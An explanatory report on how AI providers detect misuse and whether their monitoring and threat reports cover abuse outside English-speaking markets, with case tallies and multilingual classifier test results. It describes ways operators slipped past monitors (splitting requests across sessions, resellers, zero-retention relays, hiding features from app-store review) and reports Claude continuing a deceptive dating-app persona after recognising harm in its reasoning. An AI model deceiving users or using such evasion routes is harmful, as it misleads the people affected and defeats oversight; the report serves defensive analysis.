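# Whether AI providers' misuse monitoring sees abuse outside English-speaking markets

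## How AI providers detect misuse and decide what to publish

AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run AI models as a service. When someone types a request, or prompt, into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the provider's computers run the model, so the provider can see how accounts use it. Providers search this use for fraud, hacking, covert propaganda and other abuse, and close accounts that break their rules. They also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases of misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI published its first in February 2024.

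These reports are among the few inside views of how criminals and state agencies use AI. It is less clear how much they cover abuse in South Asia, Africa, Latin America and other places outside English-speaking markets. Here, "English-speaking markets" means countries where English is most people's main language, such as the US, the UK or Australia, which excludes India, Nigeria and Kenya even though they use English officially. If a region rarely appears in the reports, there may be little abuse there, or providers may have missed the abuse, or found it and chosen to write about something else. Which explanation is likelier depends on how providers detect misuse and choose which cases to publish.

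### From a prompt to a ban

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a program that labels text as probably abusive or not. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, each prompted or trained to spot one type of violation while the main conversation runs. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic can also warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists similar tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

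A classifier misses some abuse and flags some legitimate use. Its recall is the share of real abuse that it flags, and a false positive is legitimate use that it flags by mistake. The ratio of false positives to correct flags depends on prevalence, the share of all accounts or conversations that are abusive. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 of a million conversations are abusive, and a classifier has a recall of 50% and wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate conversations. It flags 500 abusive conversations and 999 legitimate ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A more sensitive setting would catch more abuse but also flag more innocent users. Anthropic faces the same constraint. Its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's input and output) while limiting both the computing power they use and enforcement against benign content.

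A single message is often not enough to tell whether someone is misusing a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse that only show up across a whole account. Operators (the people or groups misusing a model) have learned to counter this kind of monitoring. In one Iranian case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the operator broke the job into small pieces and spread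 them over later sessions.

People then review what the software has flagged. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case for closer study. Only a limited subset gets an in-depth investigation. A letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes one case. In June 2025 an automated system flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. OpenAI banned the account after human review but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed. This miss occurred in an English-speaking market, and OpenAI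 discovered it through information from outside the company.

The other main way providers find misuse is through outside information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that leads, which first point investigators to a case, come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) adds reports from users and notices from third parties. Partner leads have been used since the earliest threat reports by AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* credits information from Microsoft for the five groups it describes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini and on the casework of Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that organisations call in after a break-in, so leads from that casework exist only where the victim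 could call Mandiant in.

Investigators also search for misuse on their own initiative. Anthropic has called its intelligence programme a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection does not catch, and its staff monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse. Investigators search in areas that already interest them. Anthropic found a network of about 70 fake news sites, which published many articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, through its existing investigations into influence operations (covert efforts to sway public opinion) in the region. It also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Searches like these do not find abuse in countries that nobody has chosen to search, however much occurs there.

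After an investigation, the provider bans the accounts, names the people behind them where it can, and shares indicators such as web domains and network addresses with other companies and governments. It also uses the findings to update its classifiers. This probably widens existing differences in detection between regions, because operations that resemble past cases become easier to flag, and regions with few investigated cases supply few examples to learn from.

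### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider can normally read the prompts, the model's outputs and any files the user uploads. It also holds registration details, network addresses and billing data, which are sometimes more revealing than the text. OpenAI linked a cluster of Chinese-language accounts more firmly to a known hacking group partly because outside reports described phishing messages sent from an email address that was also registered to a ChatGPT account. Anthropic traced one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections rented as relays.

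Providers see less of what users do when another business stands between them. Many companies build products on a model through its API, the interface that lets software send prompts directly. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets those customers choose whether to pass on an ID for each end user, and without IDs thousands of people can look like one account. Some customers also have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep the content. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that used a service with this arrangement to hide prompts sent by virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

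AI providers mostly cannot see what happens after text leaves the model. In a scam, the conversation with the victim often takes place on WhatsApp or Telegram, and the money moves through a payment system such as UPI in India, Pix in Brazil or M-Pesa in Kenya. The provider learns of the chat or the transfer only if the scammer pastes it into a prompt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the main evidence for the takings of a Cambodian romance scam was the scammers' own inputs, which OpenAI could not verify. Banks and payment companies can see the transfers but not the prompts.

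Sometimes even a full conversation shows no sign of misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play product. Anthropic reported that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any exchange. Even a perfect review of individual conversations, in any language, would have found little evidence of abuse.

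An AI provider may see an influence operation's material early, while the operators are still writing it. Once the operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and depends on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. Where there are few local journalists and researchers, it will have little information about what happens after that point.

Operators can also avoid a provider's monitoring entirely by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) expected threat actors to make this move within a year, after which providers would no longer see their activity. This has happened only in part. Providers were still finding large operations in the summer of 2026, but several of the operators used more than one model. In a surveillance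 case concerning Mali, the developer used Claude to design the software, but the client ran the finished product with a model on its own premises, so banning the developer's account did not affect it.

### Where the operator is, what the prompts say, and who gets hurt

The phrase "outside English-speaking markets" can describe the operator's location, the language of the prompts or the place where the targets live, and an operation often fits one of these senses but not the others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English. They then posted the comments on X, mainly for a US audience, while posing as Americans angry about electricity bills. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two scam networks in Cambodia, one that targeted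 Indonesian men and another that posed as American lawyers and the FBI.

Each of these facts affects a different part of detection. The operator's location affects which models they can reach, and it is easy to disguise. The dating-app studio sent its traffic through a relay in the US, so a provider that sorted accounts by apparent country would have counted it as a US account. The language of the prompts affects the classifier's recall, which researchers have measured for several languages. Where the targets live determines which police forces, banks, journalists and researchers might notice the harm, and whether any of them has a contact at an AI company.

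The targets in a threat report are the first thing to check when judging whether monitoring protects people in Lagos or Dhaka, because a report can include many foreign operators and foreign-language prompts and still be mostly about harm to Americans.

### From bans to published cases

Providers publish a tiny part of what they act on. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The hub's January edition reported 1.45 million for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The September 2026 threat report, which covers nine months, describes a small number of cases in each of seven areas of harm.

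Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake, because bans cover everything from serious crime to using Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and a single operation can use thousands of accounts. The hub does not break down its totals by country or language, so readers cannot tell from them whether the regions missing from the reports are also missing from enforcement. The totals do show that false positives occur. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals, compared with about 3% in the previous half-year. The number of wrongful bans is unknown, because many people who lose an account never appeal.

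Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Choosing cases this way is useful for warning other companies about new methods, but it makes the report a poor basis for estimating how common different kinds of misuse are. A group that runs a familiar scam script in Bengali or Hausa isn't using a new technique. It might still be included because of its size, as the dating-app network was, but a small group would not.

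The quality of the evidence also affects which cases providers publish. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity over a year. They selected accounts with enough detail to match the methods used to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This excluded accounts that investigators understood less well, and unfamiliar languages and local slang probably contributed to that. Some published cases also lack a location. Anthropic withheld the countries in all five of its biological cases to protect the scientists involved.

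### How equal abuse can produce unequal reports

The steps multiply, with each share applying to whatever the previous step left over:

*published cases = AI-assisted operations × share on a monitored model × share flagged × share investigated × share published*

No provider has released these shares by region. The table uses invented numbers for two regions with exactly the same amount of abuse.

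| Step (all numbers invented) | Region A: share | Region A: operations left | Region B: share | Region B: operations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted operations | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| On a monitored model | 0.8 | 800 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Flagged | 0.5 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Investigated | 0.1 | 40 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Published | 0.25 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |

Region A ends up with ten published cases and region B with one, though none of the individual gaps is large. Three of the shares differ by a factor of two and the last by 1.25, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 1.25 makes ten. A reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that region A had ten times as much abuse. The bottom row would look the same if every share were equal and region B really had a tenth of the abuse, so readers can't tell from the count of published cases whether the difference comes from the shares or from the amount of abuse.

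The "flagged" share here is recall for whole operations, which can differ from a classifier's recall on single messages. An operation that sends thousands of prompts gives the classifier thousands of chances to detect it, and one detection may be enough. The extra chances help little if all the misses have the same cause, such as a language the classifier handles badly.

Better classifiers alone might not change the result either. Suppose region B's flagged share doubles to 0.5, giving 200 flagged operations. If investigators still investigate 5% of them, or ten, they publish two cases. But if the provider has staff for only five investigations in that region, the extra flags wait in a queue and the provider still publishes one case.

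A tip bypasses the flagging step. Suppose that outside groups report 2% of region B's 400 operations on monitored models, or eight operations, and that the classifiers had missed all eight. If investigators pursue half of these tips and publish a fifth of those they pursue, the expected number of published cases rises from 1 to 1.8. That is a bigger gain per lead than the classifiers provide, because a tip from a trusted source comes with some of the investigation already done. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui was using Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which had already been investigating the station's links to the Russian mercenary group. In a region with no such group watching, Anthropic would have had to rely on its classifiers.

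## What the threat reports of 2025 and 2026 contain

Outsiders have no regional figures for detection and investigation, so they have to work with the cases that providers publish. OpenAI's are the easiest to count, because most of them describe the operators, their behaviour and the impact under separate headings. Its three threat reports of 2025, its June 2026 report and three web pages from July to October 2026 describe 34 operations. Sixteen were influence operations and eight were frauds against individuals. Most of the influence cases name a target outside English-speaking markets. Only one of the fraud cases does, and five of the eight don't give the victims' location.

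### How the count works

Each operation counts as one case, however many accounts it used. Where OpenAI groups separate networks under one heading, each network counts as a case. This changes the count only in OpenAI's October 2025 report, where one section on scams covers at least four networks: two in Cambodia, one in Myanmar and one in Nigeria. Counting by heading would give 31 cases, only five of them fraud, so counting by network raises fraud's share of the cases. The same report describes several users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, who count as one case because OpenAI presents them as one study of individual users.

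OpenAI has also republished some cases on pages of their own, such as OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), and these don't count twice.

Each case has one type, based on the operators' goal. Fraud here means tricking individuals out of money. In two cases, people used false identities to get remote jobs in a way that resembles known North Korean schemes. These cases have their own row because the main victim is an employer. The count excludes distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another) because its target is the AI company itself. It therefore omits a campaign of more than 15,000 accounts described in The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

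The operator's country is the one OpenAI gives, even if OpenAI says only that it is "likely", and a target is a country or region that OpenAI names. Language alone establishes neither, so an operator who speaks Russian is not assumed to be in Russia, and content in Spanish is not assigned a target because it could be aimed at Spain or Peru. A case with targets both inside and outside English-speaking markets counts as outside. A lead counts only where OpenAI identifies what started the investigation.

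The figures for leads cover 29 of the 34 cases, and the figures for targets cover every case except one Iranian operation. Details of a Chinese operation called "Nine—emdash Line" come from a summary by the security company Anvilogic. The count leaves out OpenAI's February 2026 report and everything from Anthropic and Google, so the totals cover only what one company chose to publish.

| Type | Cases | Target outside English-speaking markets | Only English-speaking targets | Target not stated | Lead named |
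|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 16 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 11 |
| Fraud against individuals | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Hacking | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Surveillance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Fake job applicants | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 34 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 5 of 29 |

OpenAI places none of the operators in an English-speaking market. Eleven cases come from China, six from Cambodia, four from Russia and three from Iran. Nigeria, Myanmar, the Philippines and North Korea have one each, and one belongs to a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana. In the other five, the operator's country is unknown. So the reports don't overlook foreign operators. If anything, they contain surprisingly little about people in the US or Britain who misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI's introductions stress abuse of AI by authoritarian governments, which probably explains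 some of this imbalance.

The rule on mixed targets makes it easy for influence operations to count as "outside". Three of the 11 cases in that column were aimed at Europe, the US and Türkiye. The other eight involve places such as Ghana, the Philippines, Pakistan and Peru. The most recent is a Russian campaign from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign tried to influence politics in countries including Argentina and Bolivia.

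### Most fraud cases do not locate the victims

The eight frauds come from OpenAI's reports of February, June and October 2025 and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In a task scam, the victim takes an easy online job, such as liking posts or writing reviews, and then has to pay money before collecting the supposed wages.

| Fraud case | Operator | Languages named | Target named | Lead |
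|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam, Feb 2025 | Cambodia | Chinese, Japanese, English | Not stated | Not stated |
| Task scam, Feb 2025 | Cambodia | Urdu, English | Not stated | Meta |
| "Wrong Number" task scam, June 2025 | Cambodia | Chinese, English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German, Haitian Creole | UK | Not stated |
| Fake investment experts, Oct 2025 | Cambodia | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
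| Investment scam by text message, Oct 2025 | Cambodia | Chinese | US | Not stated |
| Scam centre, Oct 2025 | Myanmar | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Investment scam, Oct 2025 | Nigeria | Not stated | Latin America | Not stated |
| Several kinds of scam, July 2026 | Cambodia | Not stated | Not stated | WhatsApp |

The share of frauds that targeted people outside English-speaking markets could be anywhere from one in eight to six in eight, because five of the cases don't give a location. The upper figure is about the same as the share for influence operations (11 of 15), so the count doesn't show that OpenAI catches fewer scams aimed at people in poorer countries. It does show that a reader in one of those countries usually can't tell from a fraud case whether people there were among the victims.

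This is partly because an influence operation has to be about a particular place. Comments praising President Marcos, for example, are clearly meant for a Filipino audience. But a scam message offering $300 a day for writing five-star reviews would work in dozens of countries, and the phone number it is sent to may never appear in a prompt. The Myanmar scam centre used ChatGPT partly to write schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, which gave no clue to where the victims lived.

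The language used in a scam is an unreliable guide to where its victims are. In the February 2025 task scam, the accounts translated chats between Urdu and English. The Urdu speakers could have been victims in Pakistan or India, or workers in Cambodia who needed help writing to English-speaking victims. OpenAI doesn't specify which. In "Wrong Number", language is better evidence than the location OpenAI reports. The operators worked in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, so they almost certainly had targets in East Africa and among Haitians. The coding rules still make it a UK case, because OpenAI's only reference to a place is its mention of British phone numbers.

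That case is also the best evidence that AI providers can detect at least some abuse in African languages. OpenAI found it and credits AI translation tools with letting it investigate quickly. But the chats would have been easier to detect because the scammers translated each incoming message into Chinese and wrote their replies in Chinese before translating them. Even a classifier that couldn't process Kinyarwanda could have analyzed the whole conversation in Chinese.

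In all three frauds with a known target, the scammers and the targets were in different countries. The reports contain no case of Indians defrauding Indians or Brazilians defrauding Brazilians, though they do include domestic influence operations, such as a Philippine marketing company that wrote comments for a Philippine audience. OpenAI found that most scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks like translation, so a Kenyan who defrauds other Kenyans, and does not need messages in Chinese or English, may have less use for it. The count is consistent with two explanations: either domestic fraudsters outside English-speaking markets make little use of ChatGPT, or OpenAI finds or publishes few of their cases.

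The three 2025 reports also cover languages unevenly. They do not name Hindi, Bengali, Portuguese, Indonesian or Hausa as a language that the operators used in any of their cases, although these five languages together have well over a billion speakers.

### Where the leads came from

OpenAI says where its lead came from in five of the 29 cases. Meta supplied two of these leads, its subsidiary WhatsApp one, and an unnamed industry partner one. The fifth came from OpenAI's own automated detection of hacking. A company is more likely to publicly credit a partner than its own classifier, so the true share of cases that began with outside tips is probably well below four in five.

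Both leads in fraud cases came from Meta or WhatsApp. That should help people outside English-speaking markets to some extent, because WhatsApp is widely used there. But OpenAI's knowledge of fraud then depends on how well another company detects scams in those markets, and OpenAI can't learn this way about scams on apps whose owners don't send it tips.

Luck seems to have played a role too. The "Wrong Number" scammers texted an apparently random set of British mobile numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. Months later, another Cambodian network texted American numbers and also reached an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI named the first operation after the text its investigator received, but it doesn't report that either text started an investigation. These are the only two frauds in the count with a specific target country. A scammer who texts numbers in Dhaka or Lagos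 is much less likely to reach someone who works for an AI company.

OpenAI's February 2026 report adds one fraud that targeted a named country outside English-speaking markets, the Cambodian scam on Indonesian men. In the same report, scammers posing as American lawyers targeted people who had already lost money to fraud, according to Sophia's (2026) summary for Reuters. The report's other cases are closer to the usual pattern. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) lists among them a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister and accounts, probably in China, that asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings.

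### A dating-app network aimed at Americans

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the same imbalance. Its influence cases include the radio station in the Central African Republic and the fake news sites that covered the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its section on scams has only one case, with targets in the US.

The operator was the Chinese app studio mentioned in the previous section. It had more than 20 dating apps, under names such as LUMA, KIRA and HAVEN, and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles in a user's feed were personas run by Claude. Users had no way to tell which. Messages and matches used up a quota that users refilled by buying in-app coins, so the studio could earn more the longer someone kept chatting.

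The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visits, showed recorded clips if nobody was free to appear live, and kept track of users who were starting to doubt that their match was human.

The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera to reassure a doubtful user. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time to the workers, who tapped one. A third model made the profile pictures.

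The studio also tried to deceive Apple and Google. One component ran only while an app store was reviewing the app. The code used different names in each version so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link the versions. A browser inside the app could send payments to outside processors, and the studio could switch this off remotely to hide it from reviewers.

In two weeks of April 2026, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages for the personas, an average of up to 94 for each of the 25,000 or more people they talked to. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies involved. Anthropic doesn't say what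 language the chats were in, how much money was lost or what led it to the accounts.

Counting scam sections also understates the report's fraud outside English-speaking markets, because some of it appears under hacking. In one such case, a French-speaking criminal with suspected links to the hacking group ShinyHunters ran an online shop that sold stolen payment-card records and included a map of the cardholders' addresses. His platform also made several sets of stolen French data searchable, including about 400,000 telecom records with bank account numbers.

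In a Russian espionage case that is mostly about Ukraine, the hackers also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic doesn't name the country, so the people in those records can't tell from the report that it concerns them.

### Resellers

The dating-app studio got access to Claude through resellers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer the model. A reseller opens large numbers of accounts under false identities and pays with fake or stolen cards. Or it uses stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. It then sells access to people the provider would turn away. When the provider bans one account, the reseller moves its customers to another.

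This makes it hard for a provider to know who is using its model and from where. Over ten days, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One of them, probably with links to the Chinese military, was analysing security-camera footage of a single person in Chengdu. Any count of misuse by account location would have put this activity in the wrong country.

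Resellers also put multiple customers on the same account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Looking for patterns across an account works badly when its users have different purposes.

Anthropic says it often shuts down accounts from these networks through its general enforcement against fake accounts. A scammer who buys from a reseller could therefore lose access because the account's payment card was stolen, without anyone at Anthropic noticing the scam. The ban would count towards the company's published half-year total, but the scam would not appear as a fraud case. How often this happens is unknown. It probably matters most for operators in China and Russia, since people in countries where the provider sells openly have less reason to pay a reseller.

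### What selected cases can show

Published cases can't show what a provider failed to detect. Counting them more carefully wouldn't change that, and neither would using a larger sample of the same kind, such as the 832 banned hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues studied.

Comparing types of abuse within the same reports avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's influence cases don't show the same gap outside English-speaking markets as its fraud cases. For example, OpenAI investigated an operation around Ghana's 2024 election and banned the accounts before the vote, although the operation's website and social media accounts had only a small genuine following. If OpenAI had no interest in such places, or couldn't investigate there, the influence cases should show the gap too. So whatever keeps fraud in these places out of the reports, or leaves its victims' locations unstated, is to some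 degree specific to fraud.

It could still be an editorial choice, since OpenAI's stated concern with authoritarian governments covers a Chinese campaign that plants anti-American articles in Peruvian newspapers but not a Peruvian who cheats other Peruvians. Cases that outsiders found first would be better evidence that monitoring missed abuse, if the provider disclosed whether its own systems had already flagged the accounts. OpenAI doesn't disclose this for the five leads it names.

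### The claim that ChatGPT detects more scams than it helps

OpenAI's October 2025 report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. This is the one figure OpenAI has published that looks like a measure of fraud as a whole. If the estimate is right, ChatGPT could be protecting people in the places that the cases leave out, even when OpenAI never catches the scammer.

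OpenAI has described the ratio in three ways, so it is unclear what it measures. The report counts uses on both sides. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, from around the same time, gives an estimate of three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer, which it attributes to Jack Stubbs, one of the company's investigators. A recap of an OpenAI Forum event compares scam-detection interactions with scammers' attempts. These measures could produce very different numbers, because checking a suspicious text might take one message, while a romance scam can go on for weeks.

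The newsletter also puts scam checks at about 15 million messages a month worldwide. If the ratio of three compares messages too, scammers would be sending about 5 million a month. The dating-app network alone sent Claude 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 5 million a month. If OpenAI had missed one operation of that size on ChatGPT, the true ratio would have been 15 to 10, or 1.5, instead of three.

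OpenAI's count of scam use, even if estimated, depends on the scams it recognises, so each one it misses makes the ratio look better. If OpenAI recognises half of the scam use in a country, the ratio there is twice its true value, and if it recognises a quarter, the ratio is four times too high. A comparison between countries would therefore make those with the weakest detection look the best protected. OpenAI gives no breakdown by country in any of the three versions, and the newsletter's other evidence is American: US fraud losses, a poll of 1,034 US adults and a training programme for older Americans.

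## How well misuse detection works in languages other than English

OpenAI's scam ratio looks better the more scams OpenAI misses, so it matters whether detection is weaker in some languages than in others. The safety classifiers that outsiders can test do much worse in African languages than in English. In Spanish and Portuguese, they can do about as well as in English if their developers trained them on those languages. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers can't run the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own traffic.

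Some tests check how a classifier labels a text, which is direct evidence about monitoring. Others check whether a model refuses a harmful request. Refusals are indirect evidence, but a model that doesn't recognise a harmful request in Swahili would probably make a poor Swahili classifier.

Most classifier studies report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

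*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Very different classifiers can have the same F1 score. Suppose half the texts in a test are abusive. A classifier that catches two-thirds of the abuse and never flags a legitimate text scores 0.80. A classifier that catches all the abuse but also flags half the legitimate texts gets the same score, though no provider could use it on real traffic.

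### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 2,307 conversations in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Eight were "guardians", built to check conversations for violations, and seven were general-purpose models.

For the test, 155 doctors, teachers, bankers and other experts in six African countries wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke at least one of them, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. Each model being tested had to decide whether a conversation broke the rules. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for seven of the tested models, with their size in billions of parameters (the numbers a model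 learns in training).

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
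| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The middle column is probably closest to a provider's situation, since an American company is likely to write its rules in English whatever language its users write in. Even the best model in that column loses 11 points. PolyGuard is an exception. It scores slightly better in African languages than in English, but its English score is poor.

Error rates varied widely by language. When the rules were in English, a selection of the models misjudged 19% of the Swahili conversations and 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. When the rules were translated, the error rate was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the models did only a little better than chance in Nyanja. However, the Nyanja figure is based on only 39 conversations and the Luganda figure on 74.

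Some of the gap may come from bad translation. An automated check gave the Yoruba rules an average quality score of 54 out of 100, compared with 93 for Swahili. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded everything that scored below 70, which removed more than half of the Yoruba test set. They based that cut-off on 20 examples in each of four languages, with one native speaker per language. Any garbled rule that got through would make the classifier look worse. But machine translation produces tidier text than people type, so real Yoruba could be harder to classify than the test suggests.

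### Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi

For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated test material directly in 12 languages instead of translating it, with Canadian French as a separate 13th setting. They took the rules from local AI regulations and policy documents, and trained a classifier on separate examples based on the same rules. The classifier's F1 on plainly worded requests was 0.96 in English, 0.95 in Spanish and 0.97 in Portuguese. On requests reworded to sound professional or bureaucratic, it was 0.92 in English, 0.89 in Spanish and 0.93 in Portuguese.

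So enough training data in a language can close most of the gap. But the test overstates this classifier's performance, because the classifier's training data used the same rules and templates. The test also leaves out ambiguous material, because Zhao and colleagues kept an example only if at least four of five large models agreed on its label. None of the 12 languages is from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

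In this test, wording affected detection far more than language did. Across all languages, PolyGuard's recall fell from 67% on plain requests to 21% on professional-sounding ones, and the largest Qwen3Guard model's recall fell from 44% to 4%. OpenAI's commercial moderation tool caught 1% of the plain requests and almost none of the professional-sounding ones. The test is partly unfair to OpenAI's tool, since rules about AI regulation probably fall outside the categories it checks for. The tool's average F1 on six older test sets was 0.57. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, still caught 72% of the professional-sounding ones. Scammers often write like banks or employers, so these results are a bad sign for fraud detection in any language, including English.

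There is less evidence for Hindi. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a small open-weight classifier with an F1 of 86.1 out of 100 on a public test of about 29,000 prompt-and-response pairs in 17 languages, including Hindi. Because that score covers all 17 languages, the classifier could still do poorly in Hindi. The developers warn that a classifier can do well in English and much worse in languages its training didn't cover.

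### A joint test by national AI safety institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. The testers sent up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People then judged whether each response was acceptable.

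On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10–15% of the English result. On privacy, English trailed the best-scoring language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same type of harm, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. Both models date from 2024, and the institutes ran most of the tests only once.

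A third model also judged the responses, a task close to what a provider's classifier does. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese. A shortage of training text can't fully explain these differences, because there is far more Japanese text than Swahili.

The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate recall. Reviewers found 111 unacceptable responses among 800. The AI judge caught 52 of them, a recall of 47%, and flagged no acceptable responses. Across the languages, its most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The true recall in Japanese may be lower, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

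### What AI companies have published

The most detailed figures by language from an AI company measure how well a system sorts conversations by topic, rather than how well it detects misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic without staff having to read them. In a test on 19,476 harmless conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages, the system chose the right one of 20 topics 95.4% of the time in English, 95.0% in Spanish, 94.1% in Hindi and Portuguese, and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15.

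The figures by language measure how accurately Clio identified the topics of harmless conversations, not what share of abuse it would detect. Recognising that a Hindi conversation is about investments is much easier than recognising that the investment is fake. On a second set of conversations, about harmful topics, Clio's overall accuracy was 84%, with no breakdown by language. Claude wrote the test conversations, so they probably contain little of the slang and misspelling found in real chats.

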